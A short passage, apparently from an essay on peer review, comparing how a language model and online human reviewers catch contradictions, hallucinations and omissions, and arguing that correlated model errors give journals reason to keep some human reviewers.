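The experiment by Park and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because people and a model answered the same general question about the same kinds of explanation. The model caught more of the contradictions and hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms, while people were better at catching omissions. The people were recruited online and were not professional reviewers, but the pattern suggests that people and the model could each catch errors the other misses.

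Human reviewers may also have an advantage as a group. If three people each found 29% of the errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 64%. The real total would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. But three people have had different training and read different papers, while three runs of one model could all miss the same errors.

The difference matters more as a single model does more of the reviewing. When a tired referee overlooks a faulty statistical test, the next referee may still catch the same fault in another paper. If hundreds of journals relied on the same model and it consistently overlooked that fault, all of them would let it through. A journal could therefore have good reason to keep some human reviewers even after a model finds more errors than any one of them.
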